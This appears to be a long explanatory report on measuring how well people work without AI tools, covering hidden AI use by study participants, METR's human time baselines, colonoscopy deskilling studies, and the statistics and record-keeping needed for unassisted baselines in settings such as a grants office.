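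Most of these respondents had not been told to avoid AI. When Xu and Malkin asked a separate group of 50 people on Prolific not to use it, they detected no AI use. But few people on Prolific had used AI even without this request, so it could not have reduced use by much. Xu and Malkin did not try the request on Mechanical Turk. They disabled copying and pasting there instead, and the quality of the answers fell.

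Catching users afterwards is also difficult. Xu and Malkin cite research in which human readers did only slightly better than chance at spotting AI text, and they found records of pasting more useful. They could not check for certain who had used AI, so their percentages are estimates too. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer on a phone and retypes it would probably go undetected. Researchers worry about their peers as well as low-paid participants. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of people who run such studies, includes a question about whether they used AI to fill in the questionnaire.

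Closer supervision seems to work better. In METR's first trial the developers usually recorded their screens, and Becker and colleagues found three cases of cheating in 54 recordings. In the grants office, contamination of half the control group halved the tool's apparent effect. By the same arithmetic, three cases in 54 would shrink the effect by about 6%, and use by 80% of the group would shrink it by 80%. The rate of cheating may have been low partly because the tools were worse at the time, so developers had less to gain from it. The checking was also laborious. Researchers labelled 143 hours of video by hand, which covered 29% of the developers' working time.

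Recordings do not help when the rules allow tools that use AI. Becker and colleagues banned code completion based on language models but allowed search engines, some of which use AI internally. A participant could follow every instruction and still get help from AI. Researchers can also ban search, but then they are testing people without a tool that most of them had long before chatbots.

Another option is to ban AI only for the skill under study. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts at choosing and interpreting experiments, gave its 24 experts an AI model to write their code but required them to design the experiments and interpret the results themselves. Experts may find that easier to accept than a complete ban, but the resulting baseline covers only their unassisted judgement, since AI still wrote the code.

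### Human baselines for tasks that take days

Experts who are willing to work without AI are still expensive. *TasteVal* paid each expert for 4 to 16 hours of background reading before they started, and had at least two people attempt every task.

METR also needs to know how long tasks take people so that it can express what AI systems can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed on half of its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR hires skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. If one of them secretly handed the work to an AI agent, METR would record the agent's time as a human's.

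The cost of measuring one task is roughly

hourly pay × hours per attempt × successes needed / success rate.

Suppose METR wants three successes on each of 30 tasks, half of all attempts fail, and failures take as long as successes. At $150 an hour, two-hour tasks would cost $54,000 in total. Tasks that take a 40-hour week would cost $1.08 million, and METR would have to find people for 180 weeks of work.

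Some researchers decline to pay for human baselines even on much shorter tasks. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which tests AI systems that browse the web, has no controlled human baseline. It estimates that one would cost $4,950 for 110 tasks, with one person doing each task at $15 an hour, which works out to three hours per task.

METR's original tasks mostly took contractors eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report*. Longer tasks usually have estimated human times instead of measured ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the version of METR's suite released early that year. Only five of them have measured human times. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

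The estimates of how long tasks take people can rest on very little evidence. The writer of one METR task recalls in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that nobody hired to do the task so it could be timed ever succeeded. METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited, and it paid both of them more for a higher number. The contributor also distrusts the measured times, because METR mostly stopped people at eight hours and counted only successes, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. METR thinks the measured times are too long, because its contractors know less about each task than someone who does such work every day.

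The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports two estimates of the human effort needed to speed up the training of a small language model in a public contest. METR got one by interviewing two leading contributors and the other by asking an AI model. Both came to about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% of improvement, though METR described the figure as very uncertain.

Rough human times are less of a problem for estimating how fast AI is improving than for judging whether a model can do a week's work. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The estimated pace of AI progress changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

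METR's November 2026 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same article reports that the length of the tasks leading models can complete doubles every four months. At that pace, the cost of measuring people on tasks at the limit of AI's ability would grow eightfold each year. Some of the new tasks also have no automatic score. In one, models design tests of AI systems and METR's researchers judge the results, so a human baseline would need experts to do the work and more experts to mark it.

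## Does taking the AI away bring back the old level of performance?

An organisation that never measured unassisted work can still switch off its AI tool and test the staff who agree to it. In the grants office, caseworkers scored 66 in such a test, down from 70 before they got the tool. By the time of the test, colleagues who had never had the tool were scoring 74.

The users' score could fall to 66 for several reasons. They may have lost skill, so that they no longer recognise a breach of the rules and would need weeks of practice to relearn how. They may still know the rules but have dropped a habit, such as reading the budget line by line, which a reminder could restore in a day. They may be trying less hard, because a check that took five minutes last week now takes forty. Or this year's applications may be harder than last year's, in which case the staff may not have changed.

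The drop from 84 with the tool to 66 without it does not show which of these explanations applies, or even that the staff have changed. People do sums more slowly without a calculator whether or not using one has harmed their arithmetic. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction between a changed person and a missing tool.

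### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence from real work comes from colonoscopy. A doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems highlight suspected growths on the live video. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed such a system in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that turned the AI on or off depending on the date, so the endoscopists kept doing some colonoscopies without it. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. The researchers compared roughly three months before the AI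 arrived with three months after, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after its arrival.

| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Colonoscopies with an adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | Off | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived | Off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived | On | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Unassisted detection fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

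The fall changes how useful the AI appears to be. AI-assisted colonoscopies did 2.9 points better than unassisted ones from the same months (25.3 − 22.4), but 3.1 points worse than those from before the AI arrived (25.3 − 28.4). Neither difference is firm, because the margin of error calculated from the counts is about 4.5 points either way for each. Even so, a hospital with only the later figures would probably think the AI was helping, while one that could compare only with the earlier figures might switch it off.

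A randomised trial makes the later comparison when the same doctors work with and without AI. Yuichi Mori, the study's senior author, suggested in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI for this reason. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. If the control group's detection rate had fallen by six points in every trial because the doctors' skills had declined, only two of those eight points would remain. But Zhou objects that finding out whether their skills had declined would require checking, for each trial, whether the doctors had been using AI.

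The endoscopists did not find fewer of the most dangerous growths. Without AI, they found an average of 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods, and they found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. Those numbers are too small to rule out a change, but they suggest that the endoscopists were mainly missing smaller adenomas.

### Other explanations for the Polish result

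The study is a before-and-after comparison with no group of endoscopists who went without AI throughout, so anything else that changed that winter, including the patients, could have caused the fall. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, and Budzyń and colleagues argue that this makes the fall more striking. But the later patients were also younger (median age 59 instead of 62), and age matters more than sex. Endoscopists found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and in 15% of younger ones. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they adjusted for age only by dividing patients at 60, so ages within each group could still have differed between the two periods.

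A heavier workload is another possible explanation for the decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 and that tired doctors may find less. The number rose because Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The researchers counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, so the endoscopists' total workload may have grown much less than that number did. But patients from a waiting list may differ from earlier ones in ways that the records do not show.

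Some evidence also points against tiredness as the cause. In *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection*, a conference abstract from Montreal, endoscopists working without AI found adenomas in 39% of their first three patients of the day and 41% of later ones. With AI, their rate dropped from 50% to 40%. These figures only cover tiredness within a day, so they don't rule out an effect from the strain of a busy winter.

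The two centres with the highest rates before AI had the largest falls. Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist interviewed for UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, takes this to mean that the best performers are most at risk. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the larger falls could also be a return to the average after an unusually good autumn. That could explain why some centres fell further than others, but it explains a fall across all four only if the group as a whole had an unusually good autumn.

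The fall also varied widely between endoscopists. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. The five women account for about two-thirds of the missing detections, by a rough calculation from the counts. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more, and a result that depends so heavily on five people could be quite different with another five.

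Even if AI did cause the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost skill. Osmani doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose it in three months and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues similarly defend their short study period by arguing that such experienced doctors' skills would hardly change in a few months for reasons other than AI. But if their skills are that stable, it is also hard to believe that AI could erode them so quickly.

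A change of habit is easier to believe. In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov cited an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved over less of the screen when AI was on, as if they were waiting for it to mark something. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may shift their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the examination, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel. They recommend regular practice with the AI off. Inspection times might have shown whether endoscopists were being less thorough, but the study's researchers had no data on them. In their reply to the letters, the researchers called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for proper trials.

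### Colonoscopy studies that found no loss

*Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. Other colonoscopy studies have found no loss of skill, though none of them rules it out.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

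| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. For the experienced endoscopists, the counts are compatible with a change between a fall of about five points and a rise of about three. A loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely on this measure, but a smaller one remains plausible.

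The two studies may not contradict each other. The Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish ones were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore fade once the AI is gone, which would fit a lost habit better than a lost skill. The Norwegian study also left out polyps under 5 millimetres, so if the Polish endoscopists were mainly missing small adenomas, the same effect could have gone undetected in Norway. And the AI did not help the experienced Norwegian endoscopists find more polyps even while it was on. If they mostly ignored it, they had little reason to come to depend on it.

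The inexperienced group's result is harder to interpret because they were still learning. Their first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, and with no control group, a level score doesn't rule out a loss, just as it didn't in the grants office.

A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed one Japanese hospital for three years after it put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. It compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. In the rooms without AI, endoscopists whose detection rates had been high before the AI arrived improved further, and the others showed no significant change. The researchers concluded that unassisted detection had not declined. But every endoscopist worked in both kinds of room, so this study also had no unexposed doctors to compare them with.

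The two groups of patients may not have been as similar as they looked. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, Henry and East (2026) pointed out that endoscopists found significantly more invasive cancers in the rooms without AI, and suggested that the AI was distracting doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese researchers answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small, 31 cancers without AI against 16 with it, and that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, so endoscopists would probably have seen them either way. They thought an unmeasured difference between the groups was a more likely explanation. If so, that difference could also have affected the adenoma figures.

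One study found better unassisted performance among doctors who had trained with AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI with three who had trained without it. In the first 1,000 colonoscopies each doctor performed without AI after training, the AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the other group in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also seem to have spent about a minute longer on each inspection, perhaps because frequent alerts had taught them to look carefully, but inspection times are missing for 38% of patients. The result is less certain than the sample of 6,000 patients suggests, because with three doctors in each group, one unusually talented trainee could account for much of the difference.

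### Ten minutes of help from a chatbot

Randomised experiments avoid many of these problems, but most are short. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Some participants could ask GPT-5 for help with a series of problems, and could get a full answer just by typing "answer?". After about ten minutes, they lost access to the chatbot without warning and had to solve three more problems alone. A control group worked without AI throughout.

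| Task | People analysed | Solved without AI, former AI users | Solved, control group | Skipped, former AI users | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

(The project page by Liu and colleagues gives the control group's figure in the first experiment as 73%.)

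The first experiment probably overestimates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass that test without knowing any arithmetic. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 with AI, which left more weak participants among the AI users. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone on easy fractions before anyone had AI and based the exclusions on those scores. The gap between the groups shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

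In the second experiment, 61% of the AI users said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison is weak evidence that hints are harmless. The few who never used it solved 89%, although they had no more help from the chatbot than the control group did, so the groups probably differed in ability or motivation to begin with.

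Ten minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to make an adult forget how to subtract fractions. The control group had just worked through 11 or 12 problems, so some of the gap may come from practice that the AI users missed. Some of it comes from reduced effort. Payment did not depend on correct answers, and people who had just been getting answers in seconds may have found it less worthwhile to work one out. But in each experiment, correctly solving every extra problem the former AI users skipped would have closed only about half of the gap. The rest came from wrong answers, which could reflect less care or less practice.

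Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after taking the AI away and do not know whether the effect would last even an hour, so their experiments provide little evidence about lasting skill. But the results suggest that switching a tool off for an afternoon may not recover a baseline, since staff may score below their real ability simply because they have just lost the tool.

### Evidence from other kinds of work

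Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, gave 132 people logic puzzles before, during and after a 20-minute period in which some could get AI help in exchange for a small points penalty. Most people improved from the first test to the last. But those who had asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles ended up slower and less accurate than people with similar first scores who had not used AI. They took 116 seconds per puzzle, compared with 78, and put 4.2 of the six objects in the right place, compared with 5.0.

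The type of help may also have mattered. People who could get an AI to reveal the positions of three objects did about as well afterwards, on average, as people without AI. Those whose AI revealed only one object's position seemed to do worse, though this could be due to chance. The heavy users had chosen to rely on the AI, so their weaker results may partly reflect differences that existed before they used it.

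Some trials waited longer before testing people alone. Fan describes one by Barcaui in which students who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than a control group on a surprise test 45 days later. A drop in effort just after losing the AI cannot easily explain that gap. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, by contrast, people still had most of the gain from using an assistant a week later. In a trial by Shen and Tamkin, professional engineers who learned a new software library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz about it. Kumar and colleagues found a large improvement in empathic communication when people practised themselves and the AI gave feedback.

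The best-known loss, the lower exam scores in Bastani and colleagues' trial of a GPT-4 tutor, is now less certain. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues found that this result depends on the statistical method and is fragile when the method accounts for the small number of groups of students in the trial. They also describe a study of medical trainees who had taken advice from a biased AI. On later cases without AI, the trainees repeated its systematic mistake but were slightly more accurate on the kinds of cases it had got right. A single average score could have hidden both changes.

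Fan reviewed such studies in May 2026 and concluded that none supports a claim about whole populations in either direction. The trials that can isolate the effect of AI are small and cover particular groups, mostly students. AI companies' usage records are much larger but don't include scores for people working without AI.

Learning platforms with built-in tests come closest to filling that gap. Fan cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions on one such platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the problems that AI could most easily do for them. Their scores rose on unsupervised tests and fell on supervised ones.

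## What should be recorded before an AI tool is switched on?

A manager who has not yet launched a tool can avoid some of this uncertainty by recording how the staff work now. In the grants office, that record would supply U₀, the score of 70. It would also show how much the caseworkers differ and which applications they find hard.

Much of the published advice on such records comes from researchers who compare AI systems with people. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on human baselines, turned their recommendations into a checklist and used it to review 115 baselines. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support reliable comparisons. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports an audit of 101 tests for AI systems that interpret images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those had a stated time limit, so readers cannot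 tell how long people had to answer in the other 48.

### Choosing the judgements and the cases

The office should start with the judgements that its decisions depend on, such as whether an applicant is eligible and whether the budget breaks a rule. It should define them so that they still make sense after the tool arrives. For example, it should ask whether a cost is eligible rather than whether the caseworker completed the checklist, which means little once software fills it in. Scoring the quality of the caseworker's written report instead of whether the decision was correct is risky. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI can raise scores through fluent or lengthy text.

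The next step is to sample real applications, and to give each one to a caseworker who has not seen it before. A random sample reflects the normal caseload but contains few rare faults. If 2% of applications are fraudulent, a sample of 1,000 has only about 20 of them. The 95% margin of error for the share that staff catch is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the share caught and n the number of fraudulent applications. If staff catch 70% of 20, the margin is 20 percentage points either way. With 200 fraudulent applications it would be about 6 points.

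The office should therefore include more rare and hard cases than a random sample would. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for makers of software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images, accepts this approach but advises against choosing cases based on how the software performed on them. A test full of faults the tool finds easily would make the tool look better than it is.

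The raw score will be too low if hard cases make up a larger share of the test than of the real caseload. Suppose hard applications are 10% of the real caseload but half of the test, and staff decide 80% of the ordinary ones and 50% of the hard ones correctly. Their raw score is 65%. Weighted to match the real caseload, it is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77%.

If half the applications in a test have faults, caseworkers may notice and become more suspicious than they are at work. Weighting cannot correct for this change in behaviour, which the FDA calls context bias.

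### Deciding what counts as the right answer

Before anyone takes the test, the grants office needs to decide what the right answers are, or at least how it will find them. A doctor can sometimes wait for a biopsy or a follow-up scan to show the right answer, but the office would probably need a panel of senior staff to decide it.

The FDA recommends that the panel members who set the right answers not take the test themselves, and that manufacturers explain how they combine the members' opinions when they disagree. The panel should also work without the tool and finish before the launch, because the tool's suggestions might otherwise sway its members. That would make the tool, and any caseworker who followed it, look more accurate than they are.

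Outcomes after a decision can provide stronger evidence than a panel, but they are often available for only some cases. If auditors check only the grants the office paid, nobody discovers the sound applications it wrongly rejected. Statisticians call this verification bias. The office can reduce it by sending a random sample of rejected applications to the panel.

Some cases should go to two caseworkers, who judge them independently. Suppose two people agree on 85 of 100 applications and each approves 80. They would agree on 68 by chance alone, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

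κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.53.

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The office should also give some cases to the same person twice to measure how consistent each person's judgments are. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between two readings of the same image, so that readers are less likely to remember it.

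These figures help readers interpret the main scores. If even the senior panel's members disagree about 15% of applications, a caseworker who scores 85% may be doing about as well as anyone could. Agreement can also rise without any gain in accuracy, as when forty people all accept the same wrong suggestion.

### What to write down for each case

The office needs a separate row for every judgement. One row might contain the following:

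| Item | Invented entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Reject | Comparing the decision with the right answer |
| Confidence | 80% sure | Telling better judgement from greater suspicion |
| Time | 34 minutes of active work | Comparing speed as well as accuracy |
| Reasons | Staff costs in budget line 4 exceed the limit | Finding out which faults people notice |
| Tools used | Spreadsheet and search engine, no chatbot | Establishing what "unassisted" meant |
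| Who decided | Caseworker 17, six years' experience | Following the same person over time |

It is easy to forget to record how confident staff are in their judgments, and this is hard to reconstruct later. If staff catch more faults after the launch but also reject more sound applications, they may be judging no better than before and simply rejecting more, as radiologists did when they recalled more women after their clinics adopted computer-aided detection.

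Confidence ratings help to separate the two explanations. A caseworker who rejects an application with 80% confidence thinks there is an 80% chance of a fault, and one who approves it with 80% confidence thinks there is a 20% chance. Evaluators can try every cut-off for rejection and plot the share of faulty applications caught against the share of sound ones rejected. This plot is a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and a yes-or-no record gives only one point on it. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty application gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. If the curve stays the same after the launch, the staff have probably only changed their cut-off.

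The FDA recommends calculating the share of faults caught from explicit decisions, such as whether to recall a patient, rather than deriving it afterwards from ratings. The form should therefore ask for a decision before it asks for a rating.

The office needs a rule for counting breaks and time spent waiting for software so that recorded times are comparable. This problem arose in METR's study, where some developers did other work while an AI agent ran. The recorded reasons for a decision can be brief, but they help show whether someone decided correctly because they noticed the actual fault.

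*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks researchers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) argues that people and AI systems should get the same instructions, response format and access to tools. A comparison of the same staff before and after a launch should keep those conditions the same on both dates, except for the AI tool. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education because they are comparing AI with people in general. The grants office needs a sample of its own caseworkers, including slow and sceptical ones.

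The office can replace each caseworker's name with a code and store the list linking codes to names separately. It should also explain to staff who will see their scores. People who think a low score could hurt their chances of promotion may work unusually carefully on the first test, which will bias the comparison if the second test has no such stakes.

### How many cases are enough?

The number of cases depends mainly on the smallest change that the office wants to be able to detect. The fall in unassisted detection in the Polish colonoscopy study, from 28.4% to 22.4%, makes a useful example. Suppose a hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of colonoscopies it needs in each period is

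n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. With p₁ = 0.284 and p₂ = 0.224,

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.203 + 0.174) / 0.0036 ≈ 820.

To detect a fall half as large, the hospital would need about 3,400 colonoscopies in each period. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects. This raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.81 and the original 820 colonoscopies to about 1,400.

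The formula assumes that every case provides independent information. But some endoscopists find more growths than others, so 42 colonoscopies by one person say less about the whole group than 42 by different people. To allow for this, statisticians multiply n by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of cases per person and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results from the same person. With 42 cases each and a correlation of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 41 × 0.02 = 1.82, so the hospital needs about 1,500 cases in each period.

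At 42 cases each, that would take about 36 people. The Polish study had 19 endoscopists, who would supply only 798 cases at that rate. Each extra case from the same person adds less information, so if the hospital could not recruit more people, each of the 19 would have to do about 315 colonoscopies, or about 6,000 in total. With a correlation of 0.03, no number of cases from 19 people would be enough, because they could never provide more information than about 630 independent cases (19 / 0.03).

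These calculations assume different people worked in each period. If the same people work in both and their performance changes by similar amounts, the differences between them largely cancel out. The hospital then needs fewer cases, provided it recorded who did each colonoscopy.

### Comparing people with and without the tool

Before launching a tool, an organisation can test the same people on the same cases with and without it. In medical imaging, this is called a reader study. US regulations require makers of certain image-analysis software to show that it improves readers' performance. In its non-binding guidance on how to show this, the FDA says the most relevant comparison should generally be readers working without the software. It also accepts other comparisons, such as an older device or, for software meant to act as a second reader, two clinicians.

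In the most efficient design, every reader judges every case both with and without AI, so that unusually good readers and unusually easy cases don't favour either condition. A reader can do this in two ways.

In a sequential study, the reader judges a case alone, then sees the software's marks and decides again. The second judgement comes only minutes after the first, but it benefits from extra time as well as from the software. Readers may also be less thorough the first time because they know help is coming, which makes the software look more useful than it is. One remedy is to withhold the software from some randomly chosen cases and tell readers which ones only after they have made their first judgement.

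In a cross-over study, readers judge half of the cases with the software and half without it. At least four weeks later they swap the two halves, so any difference between the sessions cancels out. But by the second session everyone has used the software, so the unassisted scores from that session are not a strict baseline of how well people judged before using it. An office that wants such a baseline should test everyone without the tool before the cross-over begins.

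People may also behave differently in a study than at work. The FDA points out that readers in a study know their answers will not affect a patient's treatment. This may make them less careful, or they may be more careful because someone is marking their work.

*Radiologist Self-training* compared 325 readings of mammogram test sets at workshops with 237 in clinics, by a total of 335 Australian radiologists. It found no significant overall difference, so the location may not matter much. But the radiologists in both places knew they were taking a test, so the result cannot show that test scores match everyday performance. Computer-aided detection looked promising on prepared mammograms but failed to help in American clinics. To check whether test scores match everyday work, the grants office could have its panel re-examine a random sample of each caseworker's recent decisions and compare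 the results with the caseworker's test scores.

Hospitals can rarely rely on other people's trials in place of their own records. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) describes an analysis of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the US. Only 2.5% were linked to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated just three for clinical effectiveness.

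### Running the tool silently

In a silent trial, the tool runs on live cases and stores its output, but the people making the decisions cannot see that output. This avoids the artificial setting of a test. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes the lack of local evidence on how medical AI performs as a major gap, and silent trials are one way to fill it.

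*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a silent trial at GOSH, a London children's hospital, in the first half of 2024. At the start of each of 1,052 admissions, a model predicted how long the child would stay. Researchers hid the predictions from clinicians and later compared them with the actual stays. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes another trial, whose hospital could approve it as a service evaluation because the AI did not change patients' care.

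Checking the model's predictions against outcomes shows how accurate the model is. A hospital that wanted an unassisted baseline from the same trial would also have to record what its doctors predicted. Doctors may never write down how long they expect a patient to stay, so this takes more planning than it does for grant applications, where a decision already exists.

If the grants office records both, it can compare its staff with the tool on each application. Suppose that out of 100 applications the staff decide 70 correctly and the tool 75:

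| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Staff right | 55 | 15 |
| Staff wrong | 20 | 10 |

If someone could always tell whether to trust the staff or the tool, 90 decisions would be correct. The actual number will depend on how often the staff accept the tool's advice in the 20 cases where only the tool is right, and how often they reject it in the 15 cases where only they are right. A silent trial cannot predict this because the staff don't see the tool's advice.

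*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* lists edits, overrides and acceptances among the evidence hospitals can gather once staff see an AI's output, but none of these shows what staff would have decided without the AI.

Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review led by the university's researchers found no clear guidelines for silent trials and large differences in how hospitals run them and what they measure.

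### The consultants' first task

Even one short unassisted task can make a later trial more informative. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* tested 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group in 2023. Every consultant first did a task without AI. They then did the main task under one of three randomly assigned conditions: without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in using it.

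The first task closely resembled the second. One group of 385 consultants developed an idea for a new drink and then one for a new shoe. The other 373 advised a company's chief executive on which sales channel to focus on, and then on which brand. Consultants who made an honest effort earned recognition that counted towards their annual bonuses, but the bottom 5% of performers lost it. Graders of the product ideas did not know who had used AI.

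The researchers adjusted their results using the first task. In the shoe task, this made little difference to the estimated effect on quality, because random assignment had already made the groups similar. Access to GPT-4, without training in how to use it, raised scores by 1.31 points on a ten-point scale before the adjustment and 1.33 after.

Adjusting for consultants' time on the first task and a few personal characteristics made more difference to the estimated time saved on the brand task. Consultants with GPT-4 alone finished 407 seconds sooner than those without AI before the adjustment, and 280 seconds sooner after it. Chance had probably put more fast workers in the group with GPT-4 alone. The adjustment also reduced the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, from 122 to 96 seconds. Without it, the researchers would have needed about 60% more consultants to achieve the same precision.

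The first task also let the researchers divide consultants by skill. In the product experiment, those who scored in the bottom half on the first task gained the most from AI. Part of that gain may be regression to the mean, because the researchers measured it by comparing AI users' scores on the two tasks. Comparing these consultants with the bottom half of the control group would remove most of the problem.

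The brand task also shows why correctness should be recorded separately from the quality of the writing. Without AI, 84% of consultants recommended the right brand, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had training. Yet graders who did not know the right answer rated the AI users' recommendations as 18% to 25% more coherent and persuasive. GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer models may well solve that task, but an office that graded only the quality of its caseworkers' reports could still miss a rise in wrong decisions.

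### Keeping the results case by case

Average accuracy can also stay the same while people get different cases right. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Many items resembled AI oversight work, such as deciding whether a model was being deceptive or whether its plan was unsafe. At least three people judged each item in each condition, and the researchers used the most common answer.

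One group worked without AI. A second group saw up to three possible answers from an AI model, Sonnet, with a short reason for each. A third group worked with Gemini, which split the question into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. Overall accuracy was 62.5% without AI, 61.7% with Sonnet and 64.5% with Gemini.

The researchers also had each model answer the items by itself. For every 100 items, the results for Sonnet work out as follows:

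| Items that people got right | Sonnet right (65.3 items) | Sonnet wrong (34.7 items) | All 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 49.8 | 12.7 | 62.5 |
| With Sonnet's suggestions | 54.6 | 7.1 | 61.7 |

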